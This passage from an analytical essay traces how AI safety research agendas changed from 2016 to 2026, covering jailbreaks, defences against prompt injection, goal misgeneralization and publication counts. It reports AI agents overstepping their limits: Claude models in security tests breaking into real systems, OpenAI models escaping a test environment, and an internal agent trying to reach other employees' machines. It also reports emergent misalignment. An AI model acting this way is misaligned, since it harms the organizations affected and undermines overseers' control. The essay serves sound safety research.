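Other writers adopted the 2021 categories but did not always keep the boundaries between them. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes the 2021 version of robustness as resilience to adversaries and out-of-distribution situations, which keeps both parts of the definition. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) uses all four categories but puts alignment under a separate hard problem. It argues that developers have to recognize where a system will fail in order to build one that works properly or "fails gracefully in all conditions". This puts detection back under robustness, which is closer to the 2016 view than to the 2021 one.

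A broader group of researchers produced *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) after a meeting in Singapore. It defines robust systems as those that behave as intended in a wide range of circumstances, including when they receive unfamiliar inputs or inputs designed to make them fail. The research listed in its "Robustness" section is much narrower than this definition. The section's three parts cover harmful inputs, tampering (changing a model's internal numbers) and distillation (here, training another model to imitate the original without permission), and all three are mainly about people who attack or misuse a model.

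A second meeting led to an update, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026). More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including Hendrycks and Stuart Russell, a co-author of the 2015 research priorities. The update made the section titles more accurate, changing "Robustness" to "Adversarial Robustness" and "Robustness testing" to "Red-teaming", which means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave.

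| Agenda | Adversaries | Rare events and shift | Safe exploration |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Open Problems in AI X-Risk* | "Adversarial Robustness" | "Anomaly Detection" | No heading |
| *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) | "Robustness" and "Robustness testing" | Mentioned under "Robustness testing" | No heading |
| Bengio and colleagues (2026) | "Adversarial Robustness" and "Red-teaming" | Mentioned under "Red-teaming" | No heading; sandboxes come under "Avoiding hazardous capabilities" |

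Both editions say that tests should cover "unprecedented 'black swan' events" as well as attacks, but they mostly discuss attacks. The main exception is a passage on systems made of several agents. A self-driving car that is safe among human drivers may be unsafe among other self-driving cars, which behave slightly differently from human drivers. This is a distributional shift in the 2016 sense, although neither edition calls it one there.

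Later agendas kept the 2021 agenda's greater emphasis on adversaries more than its other changes. Some of the same people worked on several of these agendas, so they are not independent evidence.

### From altered images to jailbreaks

The adversaries also changed after 2021, when most experiments still measured resistance to small changes in images. *Open Problems in AI X-Risk* defended this focus a year later, arguing that attacks on image models were already very strong while those on text models were weaker, so researchers preparing for powerful optimizers would learn more from images. It also noted the objection that little knowledge seemed to transfer between image and text models.

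Language models soon became the main target. Developers train them to refuse some requests, such as those for help with a crime, and a jailbreak is a prompt that defeats those refusals. The attacker can use any text that works, rather than having to make small changes to a harmless prompt. Jailbreaks are the kind of attack that Hendrycks and colleagues had asked researchers to study, because people can see them and defenders do not know them in advance.

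They also blur the 2016 agenda's distinction between attacks on a legitimate system and abuse, in which the wrongdoer controls the system. Someone who jailbreaks a company's chatbot is attacking the company's safeguards in order to abuse its model. Someone who can download the model controls the safeguards too. The 2025 edition of *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reported that a few dozen steps of further training could often undo the best protections against tampering. A year later, Bengio and colleagues reported that the best methods of removing dangerous knowledge could withstand up to several hundred steps, which is still very little training.

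Jailbreaks remain common in models that companies keep private. Bengio and colleagues report that one large competition in 2025 produced more than 60,000 successful exploits against 19 production systems, an average of over 3,000 per system. The total does not measure how likely a single attempt is to succeed, because it also depends on the number of attempts. Bengio and colleagues add that developers have made safeguards much harder to get past, though skilled attackers still succeed.

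*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes one example of such progress, a defence that uses separate models to screen a language model's inputs and outputs. It reduced the success rate of 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%. It also raised the refusal rate for users' ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points and needed about 24% more computing power.

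An attacker who can keep trying has much better odds than 4.4%. If every attempt had that chance independently of the others, the probability of at least one success in $n$ attempts would be

$$1-(1-0.044)^n$$

If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be about 51% for 16 attempts and 89% for 50. Real attempts are not independent, and a company can block an account after several suspicious requests, so these figures only illustrate why a low average success rate may not be enough.

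In the 2021 agenda's terms, this defence works mostly by monitoring. Classifiers around the language model detect malicious use, while the model itself may be as vulnerable to attack as before. But attackers can also target the classifiers, so they need adversarial robustness too.

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested twelve recent defences against jailbreaks and related attacks. They adapted their attacks to each defence and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although the original papers had mostly reported attack success rates near zero. Many researchers were still testing their defences against attacks that had not been adapted to them, a problem Carlini had also found in defences for image models in 2018 and 2020.

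### Instructions hidden in what an agent reads

Jailbreaks usually come from the user, whereas in prompt injection someone else hides instructions in a web page, email or other material that an agent reads for the user. Bengio and colleagues list defences against prompt injection among the priorities for AI agents, which can take actions as well as produce text.

*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to a company's documents and messages. A specially written email could make Copilot expose sensitive data without the user clicking on anything. Researchers reported the flaw publicly and Microsoft patched it.

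The weakness is hard to remove because the agent receives both its instructions and the material it reads as text. A user who asks for a summary of an email does not want the agent to obey the email, but the same user might later ask it to follow the directions in a colleague's email. A filter that blocks everything resembling an instruction would stop that second task as well as the attack.

The harm an attack causes depends on what the agent can do. Qi and colleagues point out that an injected instruction may make a chatbot write something misleading, but may make an agent with tools run code or send out private files. Robustness in the 2021 sense would make the agent harder to fool, while limiting its access reduces the harm even after someone has fooled it. Limiting access was closer to how the 2016 agenda approached safe exploration.

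### From distributional shift to misgeneralization

Researchers studying distribution shift have increasingly examined whether a system will pursue the right goal in a new situation. The 2021 agenda called pursuing the wrong goal a competent error, and most later work calls it misgeneralization.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) gave the standard demonstration in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past monsters and gaps to reach a coin. The game generates its levels automatically, so the agents could not memorize a route. In the training levels, the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers tested the agents on levels with the coin in random places, the agents still avoided the obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

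The training rewards could not have taught them otherwise. Write $R_{\text{coin}}$ for a reward for touching the coin and $R_{\text{end}}$ for a reward for reaching the end. With the coin always at the end, every policy earns the same under both:

$$\mathbb{E}_{p_0}[R_{\text{coin}}]=\mathbb{E}_{p_0}[R_{\text{end}}]$$

An agent may learn either goal, and running right seems to have been easier to learn. More training of the same kind would not help, but the researchers found that moving the coin in even a small share of the training levels made the agents much less likely to miss it. If the coin is somewhere else in 2% of 100,000 levels, for example, the agent has up to 2,000 chances to learn the difference.

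Amodei and colleagues mainly worried about a different kind of failure. A speech recognizer loses some of its skill when it meets an unfamiliar accent, and if it is well calibrated, its confidence falls too. The CoinRun agent keeps its skill, and it could be perfectly calibrated about whether it will clear the next jump and still run past the coin. An anomaly detector might not help either, since a coin in the middle of a level hardly looks unusual.

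In the classification that Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025) use in *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*, the coin's position is a spurious correlation, a pattern in the training data that does not cause the outcome and that changes when the model is in use. They treat spurious correlations separately from the kind of shift that importance weighting is meant to correct. They also report that language models still produce inappropriate content under distributional shift, despite much work on alignment.

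One such shift happens when developers turn a chatbot into an agent. According to Bengio and colleagues, AI agents are often more likely to comply with harmful requests than the same language models used as chatbots. The model has the same knowledge in both cases. A plausible explanation is that it learned to refuse mainly in conversations, and that this training carries over only partly to tasks with tools.

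Training on a narrow task can also change a model's behaviour far outside it. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user it was insecure. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, the trained model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should rule over humans, while the original model gave almost none. The effect did not appear when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class.

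The code was equally insecure in both cases, so the model seems to have learned something about what kind of assistant would write it. Unlike the CoinRun agents, which learned a goal that happened to fit their training, this model learned a habit that spread well beyond its training. The questions were chosen because they seemed likely to reveal the effect, so the 20% figure does not estimate how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use.

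Neither edition of the Singapore agenda makes misgeneralization a main heading. The 2025 edition covers a similar problem in a passage on stress-testing specifications, where it warns that a specification suited to familiar inputs may reward unacceptable behaviour in new circumstances. Bengio and colleagues discuss how far good behaviour generalizes as part of the study of how models think and behave. The problem of distributional shift has therefore spread further than it had in 2021, into research on objectives and on the apparent personality of a model.

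### Robustness tests and general capability

If ordinary progress makes a model better at a safety test, a higher score may be weak evidence of progress in safety research. *Open Problems in AI X-Risk* therefore considers how much general progress would help with each problem. It says that greater capability barely helps adversarial robustness, and that most methods for resisting image attacks do not make models more capable. It makes an exception for difficult text written by people, because training on it seems to improve a model's general abilities.

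Ren, Basart and colleagues, including Hendrycks, tested this kind of claim in *Safetywashing* (2024). They combined models' scores on standard tests, such as tests of knowledge and reasoning, into one measure of general capability and checked how closely safety benchmark scores correlated with it. Scores on older tests of robustness to difficult text tended to rise with capability, but resistance to jailbreaks did not. The Brier score, which combines accuracy and calibration, was closely correlated with capability, while calibration error alone was only weakly correlated with it.

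This evidence supports treating resistance to attackers as a separate problem that making models larger will not solve on its own. It is weaker evidence about rare events, because a benchmark of difficult examples contains only those that someone has already found. A correlation across existing models may also change when developers train for a particular test. A problem that general progress tends to reduce can still do a lot of harm before it is solved.

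### Harm while testing agents

In 2026, AI agents began to cause real harm before deployment. Whether this brings back the 2016 problem of safe exploration depends partly on whether the agents were still learning when they caused the harm.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three security tests in which a Claude model reached the internet and gained unauthorized access to an organization's real systems. Anthropic later found a fourth case. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the models' instructions said they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. As is usual in such tests, the models also lacked the safeguards against cyberattacks that Anthropic puts on its released models.

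These cases fit the 2016 definition of an accident, which is unintended and harmful behaviour from poor design, if the test environment counts as part of the design. They also look like competent errors, because the testers wanted the models to break into a practice system and the models carried out the same routine on real systems. The models were not exploring in the strict sense, because a test does not normally change the model and nobody intended them to learn from the break-ins.

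Unlike the 2016 cleaning robot with its wet mop, the models knew of the danger, since current language models know a great deal about hacking and why it is illegal. They had to judge whether their surroundings were real, and Anthropic found that they discounted evidence that the surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly.

An agent that is fairly sure it is in a simulation should still consider the small chance that its surroundings are real. Suppose that completing the task earns 1 point and breaking into a real company loses 1,000. An agent that weighed these correctly would stop if it thought the chance that the company was real was more than about 1 in 1,000.

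Such cases are also hard to find afterwards. Infosecurity Magazine reported that Anthropic first used an AI agent to search 141,000 transcripts of tests in which Claude might have reached the internet, and that this search missed the fourth case. A broader search of 481 million transcripts found no others. If each of the first three incidents had appeared in just one of the 141,000 transcripts, someone who read 10,000 of them at random would have had about a one in five chance of seeing at least one.

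Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test by the UK government's AI Security Institute, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the live internet. Better isolation would have prevented the harm in the other cases, but here the testers had deliberately given the model internet access and were relying on it to stay within its instructions.

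A related incident at OpenAI involved Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic noted that OpenAI had disclosed on 21 July 2026 that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. In Anthropic's own tests, by contrast, a mistake had left the connection open.

### Harm while training agents

The 2016 problem applies more directly to training. Developers now use reinforcement learning to make language models better at tasks such as programming, and the models learn partly by trying actions and running code they have written. Qi and colleagues still treat this as a safety problem. They say that common training methods need constraints to keep the agent safe "during the exploration phase" and are also prone to reward hacking.

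Their survey also describes training an agent only on records of past actions, so that it doesn't need to explore. A medical agent could learn from patients' files without trying a dangerous dose on anyone. But the files contain only doses that doctors chose to give. If the agent later must treat a patient unlike those in the files, or evaluates a dose that no doctor tried, it may behave unpredictably. Reducing one of the two 2016 problems, unsafe exploration, can therefore worsen the other, distributional shift.

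OpenAI changed its training after the Hugging Face incident and after internal tests suggested that an upcoming model might be extremely capable at cyberattacks. In August 2026, SecurityWeek reported that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it planned to release and was holding back its largest planned training run. OpenAI also began requiring stronger sandboxes, closed environments for running untrusted code, and rearranged its networks so that an agent that took over one task could not reach the internet through that alone.

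One can interpret these rules as bounded exploration, in which an agent may act freely inside a region where even its worst action is recoverable. For example, a model in a sealed sandbox can delete files or crash a program, and the developers can restore the sandbox and start again. The match is imperfect in at least two respects.

The first concerns the boundary. A quadcopter that practises high above the ground does not try to lower its altitude limit, but a model trained on computer security may find a flaw in its sandbox. It may also have a reason to exploit the flaw if something outside would raise its score. The boundary therefore has to withstand an adversary as well as mistakes. Developers can also be wrong about whether the boundary exists, as they were in Anthropic's tests. The 2016 agenda had recommended a sandbox only as a remedy for reward hacking.

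The second concerns what happens after training. Many agents will use the live internet once people start working with them. If they train without it, they may not learn how real websites respond or when an action affects a real person. Developers can imitate the internet inside the sandbox, but any imitation leaves things out. Held and colleagues noted the same difficulty in 2017 with robots that train in isolated rooms.

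Some exploration will therefore happen in use, as it did in a minor case at OpenAI. OpenAI replayed situations in which an agent working inside the company had misbehaved, to see how much a new monitoring system would catch. The system caught considerably more than before, and OpenAI judged everything it missed to be low-severity. In one of the missed cases, the agent noticed that a computing resource it had been using was gone. It looked around on other machines under the same user's name and tried, without success or good reason, to get into some that belonged to other employees. The agent detected a change in its surroundings and looked for information, which is roughly what the 2016 agenda proposed that agents learn to do, but it had not learned where to stop.

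## Competing explanations of the changes

In 2021, "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" dropped safe exploration as a named problem without giving a reason. By 2026, harm during the testing and training of AI agents had made something like it a practical concern again. At least four things could explain the omission and the new prominence of adversaries: the paper's intended readers, the results of earlier experiments, a wider idea of safety, and the authors' own research interests. These explanations are compatible, and more than one is probably true.

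### Winning over machine learning researchers

Hendrycks gave his own account in issue 167 of the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of safety research by Rohin Shah. He wanted more than a third of machine learning researchers to work on safety, and thought that an agenda only about artificial general intelligence would never attract that many. He planned to win them over by offering interesting problems and making safety work prestigious, rather than relying on philosophical arguments. The 2021 agenda therefore avoids the abbreviation "AGI" and mostly hints at existential risk. Hendrycks and a co-author later wrote in "Open Problems in AI X-Risk" that much of the academic audience would not have been receptive to a full discussion of that risk.

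Hendrycks also warned that the safety community would fail to grow if its members sneered at people whose work, such as research on adversaries, was useful for both near-term and long-term safety. This is fairly direct evidence that he saw adversaries as a topic that could bring in more people.

Hendrycks's comments on reinforcement learning may explain what happened to safe exploration. Most machine learning researchers worked on things like text and images and did not use reinforcement learning. Hendrycks expected the most dangerous failures to come from agents that make sequences of decisions, but thought researchers could often study the relevant problems better outside gridworlds and simulated robots. He wrote that much useful safety research "does not need to be cast as a reinforcement learning problem". Researchers can study attacks or anomaly detection with a fixed set of photographs,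 but not safe exploration, because that problem only arises when an agent's own actions determine what it learns. Hendrycks did not mention safe exploration, so the connection is an inference.

The main difficulty with this explanation is that the 2016 agenda had much the same aim, so the aim alone can't explain why the lists differ. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also addressed machine learning researchers, and Olah presented it as a way to ground safety concerns in real research.

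Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, found that research on robustness, most of it about adversarial examples, grew slowly from about 2015 and took off around 2017. Authors who wanted to interest machine learning researchers in 2021 could therefore expect many of them to know about adversarial attacks already, which was much less true in 2016. But popularity can't have been the only consideration, because the 2021 agenda also includes value clarification, which involves building systems that can do philosophy at an expert level, although its appendix rates this area as having few papers and poor prospects for now.

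Hendrycks adapted his account to his readers in both the 2021 paper and his newsletter comments. The paper plays down existential risk for academics, while the comments relate nearly every problem to it, for readers who were more likely to care about it. For instance, he explains in the comments that adversarial robustness is included because it is needed to address proxy gaming. Neither text is a neutral record of why the four authors chose their problems, and the comments are from Hendrycks alone.

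Shah did not reply to these comments in the Alignment Newsletter. His only related remark was to welcome a new newsletter by Hendrycks on empirical safety research. He said the papers it covered were relevant to safety, but that he didn't have time to read them all alongside other work on alignment. That fits Hendrycks's account of two research communities that paid little attention to each other.

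### What experiments had shown

In their section on related agendas, Hendrycks and colleagues attribute some of their new problems to recent progress in machine learning, and give unexpected abilities in large pretrained models as an example. Hendrycks added in the newsletter that he had started collecting ideas for the paper five years earlier. He thought the paper would have been far more confused if they had written it in autumn 2020, because it took about a year to adjust to GPT-3. Recent progress is a good explanation for the problem of hidden capabilities, since no language model comparable to GPT-3 existed in 2016.

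Research results may also explain why adversaries became more prominent. In 2016, researchers knew about adversarial examples but could still hope for a fairly quick solution. By 2021, defences had repeatedly failed. Hendrycks pointed out that there was still no reliable classifier for unusual inputs, even for handwritten digits, which classifiers had long handled well in ordinary tests. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, described all contemporary machine learning systems as vulnerable to attack and called this a serious problem for existing alignment proposals.

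However, results from Safety Gym and WILDS showed that safe exploration and distributional shift were also unsolved. If problems kept their place in the agenda because they were unsolved, safe exploration should have kept its place too.

Lack of progress can also make researchers abandon a topic. Hendrycks observed that inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer people's goals from their behaviour, had been very popular but was now neglected, possibly because progress had become difficult. An explanation based on results therefore has to account for why failure made attacks a more prominent problem and unsafe exploration a less prominent one. One possible reason is that attacks affected nearly every kind of model, while unsafe exploration affected only agents that learned by trial and error, few of which were in use in 2021.

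### A wider idea of safety

The 2016 agenda was about accidents, while the 2021 agenda also covers attackers, misuse and bad decisions by institutions. The 2021 appendix adapts a framework that the US Department of Defense used for managing risk. Three of its categories cover the risks that a machine learning system will not operate reliably, that an organization will fail to operate it safely, and that society's institutions will handle it badly. The fourth covers future versions of all three. Hendrycks and colleagues replaced a category about managing personnel with the one for machine learning systems.

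Amodei and Steinhardt, who co-wrote the 2016 agenda, had also turned to misuse. They were among the many contributors to *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 report that the 2021 agenda cites in its discussion of anomaly detection. Hendrycks also addressed misuse in a talk, *Surveying Safety Research Directions*, where he discussed people who might use AI to build bioweapons and recommended several lines of safety research instead of a search for one complete solution.

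A wider idea of safety most naturally explains the two systemic safety problems, cybersecurity and institutional decision-making. It explains adversarial robustness less well. According to the appendix, progress on adversarial robustness directly reduces only two of the four kinds of risk: risks to machine learning systems and future risks. Black Swan research also reduces the risk that an organization will operate a system unsafely.

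The wider definition of safety, which covers attacks as well as accidents, was not new either. Russell and colleagues had included security in their 2015 priorities, and the 2016 agenda supported research on it but left that work to others. Widening the definition also does not explain why a topic dropped out, since the wider definition still covers the damage a robot does while it learns. And unless something else explains why the definition widened, this account comes close to restating that new topics were added.

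### The authors' own research

Another possible explanation is that, in the 2021 agenda, Hendrycks and his co-authors promoted the problems they knew best. Neither the paper nor Hendrycks's comments give this reason, so it is an inference, based mainly on the reference list. Before 2021, Hendrycks had built tests that used damaged and naturally difficult photographs, and had studied attacks that a defender doesn't know about in advance. Carlini had broken many defences against adversarial examples. Both of the agenda's robustness problems were close to work that one or both of them had done.

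| Author | Works among all 210 references | Works among the 56 cited in the robustness chapter |
|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks | 13 | 8 |
| Carlini | 6 | 4 |
| Steinhardt | 10 | 5 |
| Schulman | 3 | 1 |

Hendrycks and Carlini wrote or co-wrote 12 of the 56 works cited in the robustness chapter (21%), compared with 7 of the other 154 works in the list (about 5%). (The table's rows overlap because some of the authors wrote papers together.) This shows that their expertise was concentrated in the chapter on robustness, but it doesn't show bias, because researchers usually cite their own work where they have expertise.

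Steinhardt and Schulman signed both agendas, which is evidence against attributing the changes to different authors. Steinhardt's case is less persuasive because his interests seem to have moved in the same direction as the agenda. Of his ten works in the list, he wrote seven with Hendrycks and another on certified defences against adversarial examples. Schulman's case is stronger evidence, since he had led the development of PPO and TRPO, the standard reinforcement learning methods used in Safety Gym. If each author had promoted his own specialty, the 2021 agenda would probably say more about agents that explore. However, Amodei, who led the 2016 agenda and co-wrote the Safety Gym paper, was not an author in 2021.

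The agenda's priorities may also have shaped the research, rather than the reverse. Hendrycks said he had been thinking about the agenda since about 2016, so he may have chosen his research topics because he already considered them important for safety. The agenda also covers subjects outside its four authors' own research. Its chapter on systemic safety, for example, cites no earlier work by any of them.

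All four explanations predict the increased attention to adversaries, so that change does little to distinguish them. The omission of safe exploration from the 2021 agenda is more informative. It fits an agenda written for people who mostly did not use reinforcement learning, by authors who mostly worked on other things, but not a simple policy of keeping unsolved problems or widening the subject. Still, this is one omission from one paper, and the authors might have run out of room.

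### What publication counts show

If the whole field had shifted its focus from accidents to attackers, the change should be visible in its publications. Three studies that counted safety papers reached different results, partly because they searched for different things.

Juric and colleagues searched three academic databases for papers from 1985 to 2019, adjusting their search terms until about 90% of a sample of results was relevant. They found that adversarial robustness was a large and strongly growing topic, while safe exploration, distributional shift and reward hacking were much smaller and only emerging. This agrees with the 2021 agenda's rating of adversarial robustness as its least neglected problem.

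The search terms made the gap look larger than it was. For adversarial robustness, Juric and colleagues searched for "adversarial examples" alone. For safe exploration, a paper also had to contain the term "AI", which a technical paper on reinforcement learning might never use. For distributional shift, it also had to contain "artificial intelligence" and either "generalization" or "safety". A paper about "covariate shift" or "domain adaptation" would not count unless it also used the exact phrase "distributional shift".

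Toner and Acharya, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, used a map that groups papers by how they cite one another. They found 42 groups in which at least half of the papers were about AI and at least 5% contained one of their safety keywords. After reading titles and abstracts, they kept eight groups with 15,197 papers. Three of the eight were about robustness and had 6,154 papers. The largest of these three had 4,406 papers, or 72% of the robustness total, nearly all about adversarial examples.

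The study's keywords did not include "distributional shift" because researchers use the phrase in so many areas of machine learning, so the study can't show how much work there was on it. "Safe exploration" was a keyword, but none of the eight groups of papers was mainly about it. This is somewhat better evidence that safe exploration was a small topic, although papers on it may have been scattered among larger groups about reinforcement learning in general.

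Toner and Acharya suggested that the perceived prestige of research on adversarial examples might have led researchers to neglect related problems. Hendrycks hoped that prestige would draw people into safety research, but it could also draw too many of them to one topic.

They also found that the 2016 agenda was outside the eight groups, in a separate group of 1,268 papers about the future of AI, where it was the second most cited work after Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*. The agenda was meant to connect concerns about the future with practical research. Judging by the citations, the papers that discussed it still had more in common with books about superintelligence than with technical work on robustness.

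Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, got a rather different result. They searched two databases in November 2023 and followed citations from 11 influential papers, including the 2016 agenda. Of 2,783 candidates, they kept 383 after reading them, and sorted these by the kind of risk they addressed. Noise and outliers ranked first of eight types, unsafe exploration fifth, adversarial attacks sixth, and non-stationary distributions (data that change over time) seventh.

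| Study | Adversaries | Distributional shift | Safe exploration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juric and colleagues, papers to 2019 | Large and growing strongly | Small, emerging | Small, emerging |
| Toner and Acharya, map from before August 2021 | Most of the robustness papers | Not searched for | No group of its own |
| Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, papers to November 2023 | Sixth of eight | Seventh, with related work in first place | Fifth of eight |

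A likely reason for the disagreement is that Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh excluded papers whose stated motivation did not include a clear need for safe AI. A researcher can publish a new attack on image classifiers without mentioning safety, while a paper about a robot that must not crash as it learns will almost certainly mention it. Their review also relied mainly on peer-reviewed work, although many AI safety papers appear only as preprints. The two results are compatible if adversarial examples were a very large topic in machine learning generally but a smaller one among papers presented as safety research.

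The review also splits the 2016 problem of distributional shift across its categories. "Noise and outliers", the most common type, includes Hendrycks and Dietterich's test using damaged photographs and an early method for detecting out-of-distribution inputs. Amodei and colleagues would probably have put both under distributional shift. Work on this problem may therefore have been among the most common kinds of safety research in 2023, although neither the 2021 agenda nor the review called it that.

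Even a perfect count of past papers could not show whether the agendas represented the field, because agendas recommend future work. For example, interpretability, which tries to explain how models work, contributed more to the growth of safety research than any other topic Juric and colleagues studied, and Toner and Acharya found 5,004 papers in their two interpretability groups. Yet the 2021 agenda does not list interpretability as a general problem. Hendrycks explained in the Alignment Newsletter that he and his co-authors had preferred narrower problems, such as honesty and hidden abilities, because they were more tractable and neglected.

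The two agendas also had only eight authors between them. Hendrycks reported that well-informed researchers who read drafts often gave opposite advice, with some calling certain alignment problems unimportant and others calling the same ones critical, so he and his co-authors tried to include most lines of research. A problem may therefore be on the 2021 list more because they wanted to be inclusive than because researchers agreed that it mattered.

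### When a safety feature exists but people do not use it

Some critics question whether lists of technical problems describe real failures well. Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, compared three of the five 2016 problems with systems that companies had deployed. Their example of safe exploration was self-driving cars, because companies were testing unfinished cars on public roads and using the data to improve them.

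In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. Its software did not identify her as a pedestrian because she was not on a crosswalk, and the operator who was supposed to take over was looking at a phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board gave the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also found that Uber's managers could review how their test drivers behaved but rarely did, and it listed failings at Uber, which it traced to the company's "inadequate safety culture", as contributing factors. In a fatal Tesla crash in Florida two years earlier, the car could not tell the white side of a truck from the sky. The driver could have overridden the system but relied on it too much, and Tesla's method of checking his attention was ineffective.

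The 2016 agenda included human oversight as one approach to safe exploration. Both cars had human oversight, but it failed because the people involved did not carry it out. Raji and Dobbe concluded that safety research should examine engineering practice, institutions and the people a system affects, as well as whether the system does what its designer intended.

They use "safe exploration" loosely, since the companies were exploring and the cars were not trying actions to see what would happen. A few chosen examples covering three problems also can't show how often institutions are to blame. But the examples do weaken the argument that safe exploration lost its place in 2021 because it had no practical importance.

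Raji and Dobbe did not examine distributional shift, although one of their other cases seems to involve it. IBM's Watson system recommended cancer treatments based on published guidelines and research. In 2018, US regulators approved a drug for tumours with a certain genetic mutation, based on results from 55 patients, four of whom had lung cancer. Doctors revised their guidelines for lung cancer, but four patients were too few to change Watson's recommendations. The right treatment for some patients had changed although the patients had not, which breaks the assumption of covariate shift. Raji and Dobbe treated the case as one of scalable oversight, because the developers could not get patient records and had trained Watson on a substitute.

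The 2021 agenda addresses some of this criticism by discussing organizations that run dangerous systems, commercial pressure to take shortcuts, and the people who monitor a system. But most of its proposals are still technical tools, such as better anomaly detectors, which would not have helped a driver who was looking at a phone.

### How much robustness a system needs

A different criticism is that researchers may ask for more robustness than a system needs. Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, approaches this through the philosophy of knowledge, arguing that people should trust a model only if they are in a position to know that its answers are correct. High accuracy isn't enough for that, just as nobody can learn the time from a stopped clock, even when it happens to be right.

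Vandenburgh uses a condition that philosophers call safety, which is different from AI safety. A belief is safe in this sense if it could not easily have been wrong, meaning that it is also true in similar situations where the person would believe the same thing. Whether a model meets this condition depends partly on where people use it.

Suppose a model recognizes Covid from chest X-rays but also labels every SARS patient as having Covid. At one hospital, 200 patients have Covid and one has SARS, so about 0.5% of the model's Covid diagnoses are wrong. At another, 200 have Covid and 20 have SARS, so about 9% are wrong. On Vandenburgh's account, a doctor at the second hospital might not know that a patient has Covid even when the model is right, because the patient could so easily have had SARS. The model would need to be robust to SARS cases at the second hospital, but perhaps not at the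 first.

The same reasoning applies to attacks. People can gain knowledge by looking at animals in a zoo, even though someone could paint a mule to look like a zebra, because anyone is unlikely to do so. Similarly, a model that an attacker could fool may still be trustworthy if attacks are unlikely or if its owner keeps attackers away from it. Vandenburgh makes an exception for places such as social media, where nobody can secure the inputs and attackers are likely to be skilled.

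This is a useful objection to treating every possible adversarial example as equally important, and it resembles Gilmer and colleagues' complaint about unrealistic attacks. It works less well for Black Swans, because preparing only for probable shifts isn't enough if the greatest danger comes from one that nobody expects. Vandenburgh's standard also concerns how easily an answer could be wrong, not how much harm an error would do. A very unlikely error might not undermine anyone's knowledge but could still cause most of a system's harm.

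An attack can also become more likely once a system is in use, because a known weakness gives people a reason to exploit it. Public chatbots now fit Vandenburgh's exception, since anyone can type anything into them. Learned rewards are another exception, because the agent searches for their errors during training.
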